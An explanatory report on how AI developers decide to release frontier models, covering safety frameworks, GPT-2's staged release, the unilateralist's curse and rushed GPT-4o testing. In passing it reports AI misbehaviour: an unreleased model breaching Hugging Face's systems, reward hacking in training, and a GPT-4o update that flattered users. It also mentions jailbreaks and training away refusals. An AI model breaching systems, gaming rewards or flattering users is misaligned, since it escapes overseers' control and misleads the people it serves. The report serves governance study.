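# Safety precautions before releasing powerful AI: company rules and engineers' own values

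## What a release decision involves and who makes it

Before a company releases a powerful AI model, someone there has to decide which precautions are enough and whether to wait for them. The decision is hardest for frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, because nobody has much experience of what they can do. Most large developers have written a safety framework to guide the decision, a policy on which dangers they test for and what they must do if they find them. These policies differ a good deal, but under most of them a few executives make the final decision. Under OpenAI's policy, the chief executive or a person the chief executive names makes "all final decisions" on deployment. That policy is one of twelve covered in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

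### The steps of release

Developers release a model in steps rather than on a single day, and at each step they give up some of their power to change course.

During training, the model exists only on the developer's computers. Staff can stop the run or delete the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) without any user losing anything. OpenAI keeps models at this stage in sandboxes, closed computing environments without live internet access, according to its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, its account of the same post, that staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. OpenAI tightened these controls after an unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier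 RL Training* covers the incident. Some mistakes are permanent even before release, because switching a model off does not undo a break-in.

In the next stage, internal deployment, the company's own employees use the model for practical work, whether or not the company later releases it. IT之家 reports that at OpenAI this can give the model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. The company can revoke that access quickly, but it cannot recall data the model has already sent to the wrong place. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers to adapt, therefore includes checkpoints for internal use as well. Under it, staff run light tests before a new team gets access, before the model gets new tools and before it runs significant internal operations. A full assessment follows before the model goes on the market.

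In a limited release, the developer gives access only to users it has selected. It knows who they are, can ask them what went wrong and can close their accounts, although they keep whatever they have already learned or made. A general release opens the model to the public or to any paying customer. As long as the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can still tighten its safeguards or withdraw it. In the version of its policy that METR compared, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, planned to withdraw a model and replace it with a less capable one if it could not reduce the risk in time.

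Releasing a model's weights differs in kind from other releases because anyone can then run or alter the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank, Holden Karnofsky pointed out that even reliable refusals of dangerous requests would offer little protection in this case, because people who hold the weights may be able to train the refusals away. A thief who copies the weights can do the same, so a theft during training could take a model straight to the last step.

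Publishing weights may still be justified. Google DeepMind's framework allows for cases in which the company judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. The decision also depends on which models are already available. METR's template, which follows the EU's code of practice, does not require strong protection against theft for a model that is weaker than one anybody can download.

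### One model and its precautions

If a developer trains a model that is unusually good at biology, the model might speed up the search for new drugs, but it might also help a novice make a weapon. The usual precautions are meant to assess and reduce the likelihood of such misuse.

Staff begin by testing the most the model can do, using a version that seldom refuses and giving it the tools a capable attacker would have. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because better prompting or tools may later bring out an ability the test missed, so OpenAI's framework treats any single round of such testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can also differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that plain question-and-answer tests give inaccurate results for models that will later work as agents,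 carrying out tasks with tools.

The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. "High" capability requires safeguards before deployment, and "Critical" capability requires them during development as well. A threshold is the "if" part of an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has a given capability, specified safeguards will be in place before anyone uses or releases it. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, stressed that the developer must delay if the safeguards are not ready. Such commitments are attractive because people who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does.

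The weak point is deciding whether the "if" condition has been met. In the version METR compared, Anthropic's threshold for weapons depended on whether a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. Two honest testers could read the same results and disagree about "significantly". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that further testing would show that their new models had crossed a threshold. Suppose the developer of the biology model is in the same position and decides to act as if its model has crossed the threshold.

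The developer now adds safeguards, the measures that lower the risk from a model. It trains the model to refuse weapons questions, filters inputs and outputs, watches for suspicious accounts and protects the weights against theft. Then it pays people to try to break these safeguards, which is called adversarial testing or red teaming. A successful jailbreak (a pattern of dialogue that gets a model to break its rules) proves that the safeguards have a hole, but three weeks without one show only that these testers didn't find a hole in that time. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' policies for SaferAI, a non-profit, and found that none offered proof that its safeguards were sufficient for its own thresholds.

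Outside testers have less of a stake in the launch date. METR's *Featured Research* lists work on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in partnership with their developers, and on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without any company involvement. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But developers control access to their unreleased models, and often decide whether testers can publish. Stelling and colleagues looked for a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, and scored all twelve developers zero.

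The tests described so far examine what a model does under pressure. There is now also some evidence on how well a developer can predict how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tools. After release, the researchers counted the same misbehaviours in real traffic. In all, they used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

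When the true rate of a misbehaviour had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. On the kinds of content where a comparison was possible, it scored 92%, against 54% for OpenAI's standard set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning a good score in training without doing the task as intended), but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering might remove.

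The method's tendency to miss rare events is a more serious limitation. The study's threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 3 in 100,000, and successful requests for help with a weapon could be far rarer than that. Testers of the biology model would learn a good deal about everyday lying but very little about the danger that prompted the tests.

Someone must then write all this down as a judgement of risk. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. California and the EU now require large developers to document some of this. A safety case goes further by giving a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues describe the usual arguments: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that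 the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The imagined developer has decided to treat its model as over the threshold, so it can no longer use the first argument. It has to rest its case on the safeguards, which it has just found hard to prove effective. A safety case at least lets a reviewer examine and challenge the reasoning. The evidence does not settle whether "safe enough" is the right standard, or for whom.

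The next step is sign-off, which the extracts METR collected show companies arrange differently. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the chief executive or a delegate decides, including on whether to accept any remaining risk. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. At Cohere, a Canadian developer, the chief executive's final authority is delegated to the chief scientist. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates approve a recommendation, which must include an argument that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Meta's framework refers only to "a leadership team". Naver, a South Korean internet company, is unusual in giving the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee. Stelling and colleagues give the companies fairly good marks for describing how a go or no-go decision works, but conclude that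 in most of them the chief executive still has wide discretion and faces little challenge from the board.

If the developer decides to release the model, it can start with a small group of trusted users and widen access as it learns. This shows how real people use the model, but reveals little about what hostile users will try. Monitoring after general release can detect some of that hostile use, to the extent that staff know what to look for. Nine of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for plans to watch for new kinds of risk after release. The last precaution is to withdraw the model, which prevents further misuse if it runs on the developer's own servers but doesn't undo past misuse.

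### What experts and developers agree on

In the spring of 2023, much of this list was still only proposed. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 specialists to rate 50 statements about what leading AI laboratories should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Fifty-one responded, about half of them from the laboratories and most of the rest from universities and civil society.

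Every statement had a positive average score. Risk assessment before deployment and tests for dangerous capabilities scored highest, at 1.9 each, followed by outside audits of models, safety restrictions on use and red teaming, at 1.8 each. The lowest scores went to notifying other laboratories before deployment (0.4), avoiding sudden jumps in capability (0.6) and letting laboratories scrutinise one another (0.7). Telling affected people and telling a government body before deployment scored 0.9 each. Respondents supported looking for danger more strongly than warning others or holding back a much more capable model. Staged deployment and a ban on open-sourcing unsafe models scored 1.3 each, and treating internal deployment like external deployment scored 1.0. That last score is dated, because since the Hugging Face breach OpenAI has monitored every internal deployment in which a model uses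 tools.

The agreement is probably weaker than it looks. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording of the statements raised the scores. They also chose the experts, largely from people already working on AI safety and governance, and did not ask them for reasons. Pausing development when tests reveal dangerous capabilities scored 1.6 overall, but laboratory staff gave it 1.4 and everyone else 1.9. The difference was not statistically significant in so small a sample, but it is worth keeping in mind because laboratory staff would have to carry out the pause.

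Companies began publishing frameworks a few months later. Sixteen promised to do so at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025, METR had twelve policies to compare, and it counted how many contained each of nine elements.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Arrangements for accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
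| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full capability in tests | 7 |

Commitments to stop are thus less common than commitments to protect and to revise, though most companies have made them. The table shows only whether each element is present, not how strong it is. For example, xAI, which makes the Grok models, counts as having conditions for halting deployment partly because it requires a model to lie in fewer than half the cases on an honesty test called MASK.

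Stelling and colleagues scored the policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. Since some AI developer has already made each of the promises counted in that 54%, it is hard to argue that better policies are impractical. The researchers acknowledge that aviation has had decades to write its rules, and that a published policy may be stricter or laxer than what a company does in private.

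Parts of the comparison are already out of date. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that many of the measures in these frameworks are voluntary. Companies can therefore change them freely.

### Where personal values come in

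Institutional rules come from company policies, review bodies, professional codes and laws, and they bind people regardless of their private views. Individual values are the moral judgements of the people who build, test or direct an AI system, including executives. These values affect release decisions when people write the rules, when they use discretion within them, when they dissent, and when they leave or refuse to take part.

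Writing the rules means choosing how much risk is acceptable, which tests cannot determine. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, describes an open question about how to measure that risk. A developer can use a fixed historical standard, which is clear but could hold it back while less careful rivals proceed. Or it can count only the risk its model adds to what is already available, which keeps it competitive but may let the accepted level of danger rise with each release. Someone who thinks delay causes deaths by holding up useful medicine will tend to prefer the second approach, while someone who fears an irreversible disaster will tend to prefer the first. Whichever is chosen, the people who later apply the rule will see it as a technical detail.

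The policies openly give companies discretion. Some of it favours caution. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its framework, could order a full assessment of a model that the ordinary triggers had missed. Discretion can also allow less caution. Stelling and colleagues found that between February and August 2025 xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of its commitments, including those on outside testing. They understand why companies want flexibility while the science is this uncertain, but they object that outsiders cannot tell beforehand what a company will do, or afterwards whether it kept its word.

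Employees who disagree with a decision can say so. Under the policy METR compared, Anthropic's staff could report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Microsoft, xAI and G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, also scored well for protecting people who speak up. Most of the other companies scored 10% or less. Even where employees have a good way to object, the company's leaders can still reject the objection.

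The remaining options are to refuse the work or resign, and their effect depends heavily on the person's role. A chief executive who refuses to sign stops the release, but if an engineer refuses to run the last test, a colleague may simply run it instead. An engineer who resigns also leaves one fewer person to object at the next meeting. Resigning can still alert the public to a problem if the person is free to explain why they left.

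On the day of sign-off, the biology model's test results are ambiguous, its safeguards have withstood three weeks of attack, and a rival will launch something similar next month. The policy permits release if the risk is "acceptable". The chief executive believes it is, the head of safety does not, and one of the testers is ready to quit rather than take part. Should the decision rest with the people who wrote the policy, the chief executive who interprets it, the head of safety or the tester?

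## GPT-2, 2019: release in stages

In February 2019, OpenAI had to decide how to release its new language model, GPT-2. Developers began to publish safety frameworks only four years later, so OpenAI had no agreed thresholds to apply. The model was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue an opening for a page or more in fluent English, although a good sample took a few tries and the model sometimes described fires burning under water. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, which is tiny by today's standards.

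### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and said it would release only a much smaller version, without the training code or dataset. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and his co-authors called the decision an experiment and wrote that they were "not sure that it is the right decision today". They knew that some researchers could build and publish the same thing, but hoped that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what it should publish.

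In its February post, OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it announced the plan that made the case famous. It would release successively larger versions, studying the effects of each before releasing the next, and meanwhile share the biggest models privately with selected researchers.

| 2019 | Size of the newly released model | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
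| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | A large set of sample outputs from all four models, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the risks, and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | The full model's weights, and a detector for its text |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the last release to 5 November.

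Between releases, OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They also consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) divided possible abusers into three tiers: people with few skills, people able to build a tool such as a spam bot, and well-funded groups such as state-sponsored ones. In the first two tiers they found some talk of misuse but no working code. They attributed most of the talk to the headlines in February, and it had died down by mid-May. They could see much less of the third tier, the groups best able to do harm, though they knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

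Four universities and institutes studied the unreleased models under contract. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of generated news stories, and the scores rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million model to 6.72 for the next size and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI cited the small last increase as a reason to release the largest model. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and found that it could produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. At 95% accuracy, a platform that checked a million posts would get 50,000 wrong, and OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%.

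Although several of these results were worrying, OpenAI released the full model, citing beneficial uses and "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That may well have been right, but OpenAI had never said what result would have stopped the release. In August it wrote only that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change the plan, without saying how bad they would have to be. Readers in November could not tell whether OpenAI released the full model because it had passed a test or because the planned date had arrived.

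Staged release has another weakness when developers publish a model's weights. Nobody can recall the 355-million-parameter model if it turns out to be harmful, so evidence of harm can only change later releases. The method also assumes that harm from a small model will show up before the larger models are released, and that the larger models won't leak first. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later.

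OpenAI also chose its own partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, partly because researchers who depend on the developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. OpenAI would still have made the release decision under such a board, but outsiders would have had more say over the evidence behind it.

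### The people who copied it

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, thought OpenAI was wrong to withhold the full model. He spent about 200 hours and several hundred euros of his own money making a copy of it, using computing power that Google gives researchers for free. In a post dated 6 June 2019, he announced that he would publish the copy on 1 July. He argued that hiding the technology would not solve the misinformation problem, and that the public would have to learn to cope with generated text anyway. He also asked readers to send him arguments that might change his mind.

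Three OpenAI researchers talked with him for an hour. He came away with more respect for their reasoning but still intended to publish. A later conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, persuaded him not to, and on 13 June he announced that he would withhold the model. He still held most of his original views about GPT-2, but he had changed his mind about the precedent. He thought somebody would one day build a model that really was dangerous, and that by then researchers needed to be used to respecting one another's safety concerns, even those that turned out to be mistaken.

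By then he also knew that his copy was poor. In an *Addendum* he published the same day, he compared the two models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. On the LAMBADA test, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model 109.47. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had released. Withholding it therefore deprived the world of little and prevented little harm. He still withheld it because somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better model, and because publishing it would undercut what he had just argued.

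In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a better copy. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, reported perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most datasets and estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again provided. They mainly argued that OpenAI's strategy only worked if the model was hard to reproduce, and that many others could reproduce it, since two students with no experience of language modelling just had. They also argued that large language models were the best available tool for detecting generated text, so defenders needed one. Cohen told Analytics India Magazine that publication let everyone "have an important conversation about security".

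OpenAI and the groups replicating GPT-2 had trouble communicating. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had mostly been unable to find out how far other groups had got with their replications. Gokaslan and colleagues had tried several times to get technical details from GPT-2's developers, without success.

Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, a research group that publishes large models. It has defended this by arguing that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors probably cause more than 99% of the damage, and that the well-funded organisations among them can already build or buy such models. Withholding a model would then mostly hinder students and independent researchers. This argument is weaker for dangers that lone amateurs could cause, such as the weapon in the biology example.

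### The unilateralist's curse

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and any one of them could have undone its decision for everybody. The philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse (*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, 2016). They consider a group of people who all want to do good, each of whom can take some step alone. Each person estimates the step's value with some random error. If the step is in fact harmful, it takes only one person who overestimates its value for the harm to happen. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who expected "little harm" when he brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, as many other people could have done.

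Suppose that releasing a certain model would be harmful, and that each of n developers independently has a probability of 0.1 of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that they all get it right is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that at least one releases the model is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 10% for one developer, 41% for five and 65% for ten. The risk grows because more developers could make the mistake, even though each is as careful as before.

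The curse also works in reverse. If a release would be beneficial but any one of five parties can veto it, and each has a probability of 0.1 of wrongly thinking it harmful, then the chance that somebody blocks it is again 41%. Different rules for the same five developers shift the errors around:

| Rule | Chance that a harmful model comes out | Chance that the rule blocks a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
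| Any one may release | 41% | 0.001% |
| One named developer decides | 10% | 10% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote does well on both kinds of error. Somebody who cares much more about one kind might still choose another row. There is some reason to do so with open weights, because a group can reconsider a wrongly blocked release next year but cannot take back weights it has published. But a year without a useful medical tool also does harm, and the arithmetic doesn't measure how much.

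Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They describe three ways to do this. The simplest is to share evidence and reasons before acting, but that can fail if people still disagree afterwards or if the evidence is itself dangerous.

The second way needs no communication. Before acting, a developer supposes that it is the most optimistic of all those who could act, because its choice makes a difference only in that case. It then works out what it would believe if this were true. Careful bidders at auctions do something similar, because the winner is often the person who has overestimated the prize's value. In one version of the paper's model, the true value of an action and the errors in people's estimates both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. A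 person who alone can act should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 when two people can act and to 1 when four can. Few people could do this calculation for a real decision, as the paper acknowledges.

The last way is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide what to do. The group might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, if its members cannot communicate, each imagine how such a vote would go. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would lift the curse, though it wouldn't protect against that person's mistakes. A company that gives its chief executive the final word has such a rule internally, but the rule doesn't bind other companies.

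Leahy's reversal fits the last model closely, because he deferred while keeping most of his beliefs about GPT-2. It is less clear that Gokaslan and Cohen are an example of the curse. One group out of several published, as the theory predicts for a harmful release, but this would also happen if the release was harmless and the other groups were too timid, so calling the release an error requires evidence of harm.

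The 0.9% figure in the table also depends on independent errors, but AI developers read the same papers, hire from the same universities and run similar tests. If all five always made the same mistake, a harmful release would have a 10% chance under every rule in the table, so the curse would disappear and voting would have no benefit. Real developers are somewhere between fully independent and identical in their errors. The paper on the curse says that a vote reduces shared bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent. It also says that people who thought a technology too dangerous may never have learned to build it, so a vote among the builders leaves them out and tilts towards optimism.

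Conformity can also protect a mistake that most people share. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. They concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with dissenters, a point that a critical reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, builds on. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that a little extra unilateralism helped. On that view, the principle is worth following only where there isn't already strong pressure to conform. Early AI research, with its habit of publishing everything, is a plausible example, but an engineer deciding whether to defy company management is a much less plausible one.

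Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. In *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (2016) he gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch dangerous drugs. In his view, individual caution matters most where there are no such later checks. He lists rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies as examples, and thought future AI would fit all three.

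### Was the danger exaggerated?

A day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics in the field had reacted mostly negatively. They claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it for publicity. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science. Mark Riedl called the decision a "win-win-win" for OpenAI because it had done good work, made the work look more important by hiding it, and got to talk about saving the world. Unhelpfully, an MIT Technology Review headline that August described GPT-2 as "fake-news-spewing AI".

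OpenAI replied that it had never claimed to be certain about GPT-2 and that it wanted the field to practise before the stakes rose. By November other organisations had released larger models, so holding GPT-2 back no longer protected much, but OpenAI kept to its schedule because it wanted to provide "a test case of a full staged release process". An essay in The Gradient defended the decision on similar grounds, arguing that AI research could continue in the long run only if researchers considered how people might misuse their models.

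The evidence mostly supports the critics and suggests that the delay didn't prevent much harm. A copy of similar quality had been public since August, and OpenAI still found no strong evidence of misuse in November, although there may have been harm that nobody could detect. The staged release had some value as practice, but a warning that proves premature also makes the next one easier to dismiss.

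Looking back on the decision five years later, Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February post, compared forecasts of AI risk to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his comparison and adds that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20. Gokaslan and Cohen had put the price at $50,000, so a precaution that relied on the cost of copying would have been short-lived.

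### Testing open weights now

OpenAI next published the weights of a language model in August 2025, when it released two models called gpt-oss. This time its researchers tested for misuse themselves rather than waiting to see how people would abuse a smaller version. They trained the larger model to stop refusing requests, then trained it further to make it as capable as they could in biology and cyberattacks, since somebody outside was likely to try the same. They compared the result with OpenAI's closed models and other developers' open ones, and asked outside experts to criticise the method. They concluded that even the altered model fell short of the "High" threshold in the company's framework, and that it added little to the dangers of models that people could already download.

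This test is better than the one in 2019 because it examines the model people will get, including what they can turn it into, and because OpenAI set the threshold beforehand. But the company still ran the test and made the decision itself. The standard is also relative to other open models, so each release by a developer such as DeepSeek can loosen it for the next.

How reliable the result is depends on how strong the attack was. OpenAI's attempt is a demanding test because the company knows its own model well and has more computing power than most abusers. But the weights will still be available in five years, when methods will have improved and the same training will cost far less. A developer that wants to be able to reverse its decision can give access to selected users instead of releasing the weights, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

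## GPT-4o, 2024 and 2025: hurried tests and testers who were overruled

OpenAI spent nine months looking for signs of harm before it released all of GPT-2. Five years later, its staff had a safety framework and knew what to test for, but they had about a week for the main safety tests of GPT-4o. That model handles text, images and sound, and it became the default in ChatGPT. An update to it in April 2025 raised a different problem, because the measurements looked good but some expert testers were uneasy, and OpenAI had no settled way to weigh one against the other.

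### A week of tests in 2024

OpenAI's leaders had set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet it. Before testing began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Employees complained about the schedule, although they expected the model to pass the tests.

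A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, gave the Post a more favourable account. He agreed that the tests took only a week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said this was enough time to complete them. He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders. If the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests, booked human evaluators in several cities and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and promised more time in future.

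The fallback plan was a useful precaution because it let OpenAI act on a bad result without cancelling the launch. But it only worked if the testers noticed the bad result, and tired, hurried testers are more likely to miss one. The Wall Street Journal later gave a harsher account. According to Beebom's summary of it, researchers had nine days, worked 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted to launch before Google's developer conference.

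OpenAI published its detailed test results in August, about three months after the launch. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) rates four kinds of danger from low to critical, and OpenAI's framework at the time allowed release at medium or below. GPT-4o scored low on cyberattacks, biological threats and acting autonomously. It solved 19% of high-school hacking challenges, none at college level and 1% at professional level, and it failed all 100 attempts at the full task of copying itself and running independently. On persuasion it scored borderline medium. Its political texts were no more persuasive overall than professional writers' articles, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. Beebom also mentions a later finding that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's standards for persuasion. If that refers to the medium rating, the framework still permitted release.

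METR and Apollo Research, another outside testing group, assessed the model after OpenAI had launched the text version, and outside red teamers kept testing until late June. Much of their work concerned the voice features, which OpenAI had held back for further safety work, so the release was partly staged.

The hurry probably didn't let a dangerous model through, but GPT-4o was so far below most of the thresholds that even careless testing might have reached the right answer. Time matters more when a model is close to a threshold, because testers need to repeat surprising results and try harder to bring out the model's full ability. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025, it had relatively little time and used only simple software for running the models as agents. It expected more effort to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively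 little time to test*. METR added that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough to manage risk.

The number of days is a crude measure of care, however. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, argues that automated tests have let the company balance speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder. That is plausible for tests a computer can run overnight, but less so for the work of advisers, who have to read the results and decide whether to object.

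A leading safety researcher resigned within days of the launch, and current and former employees signed an open letter in June. In July, five senators cited the Post's report in a letter to Altman, which Senator Brian Schatz (2024) published. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company was dedicated to "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process", according to Bloomberg (2024).

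There is little sign that OpenAI kept its promise of more time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called this "reckless". A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing intermediate versions of models rather than the ones it released. OpenAI replied that the versions were nearly identical.

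### The April 2025 update

In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. The last made it markedly sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about how this happened.

OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, the company scores them with several reward signals, such as correctness and safety, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Other changes involved more recent data and the model's memory of earlier conversations. Each change looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

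Changes that are harmless separately can do harm together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' clicks give them 5 and 9. If clicks have a weight of 20%, the honest reply scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If they have a weight of 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. Two changes that each add 20 percentage points to the weight of clicks would therefore pass separate tests, but together they would train the model to flatter.

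People who worked on the model recall earlier warnings that overusing such signals could make it unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025).

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the launch for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, using interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving a small share of users a new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Users preferred a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

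| Check before launch | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| A/B tests | Clicks, preferences between two replies, and usage | Users liked it |
| Expert testing, known as "vibe checks" | How the model behaves in long hands-on use | Some testers felt it was slightly off |

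None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI said they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the testers used the word among themselves but not in their formal results. The difference matters because managers could have ordered a test for sycophancy if the testers had named it, but can easily discount a vague dislike.

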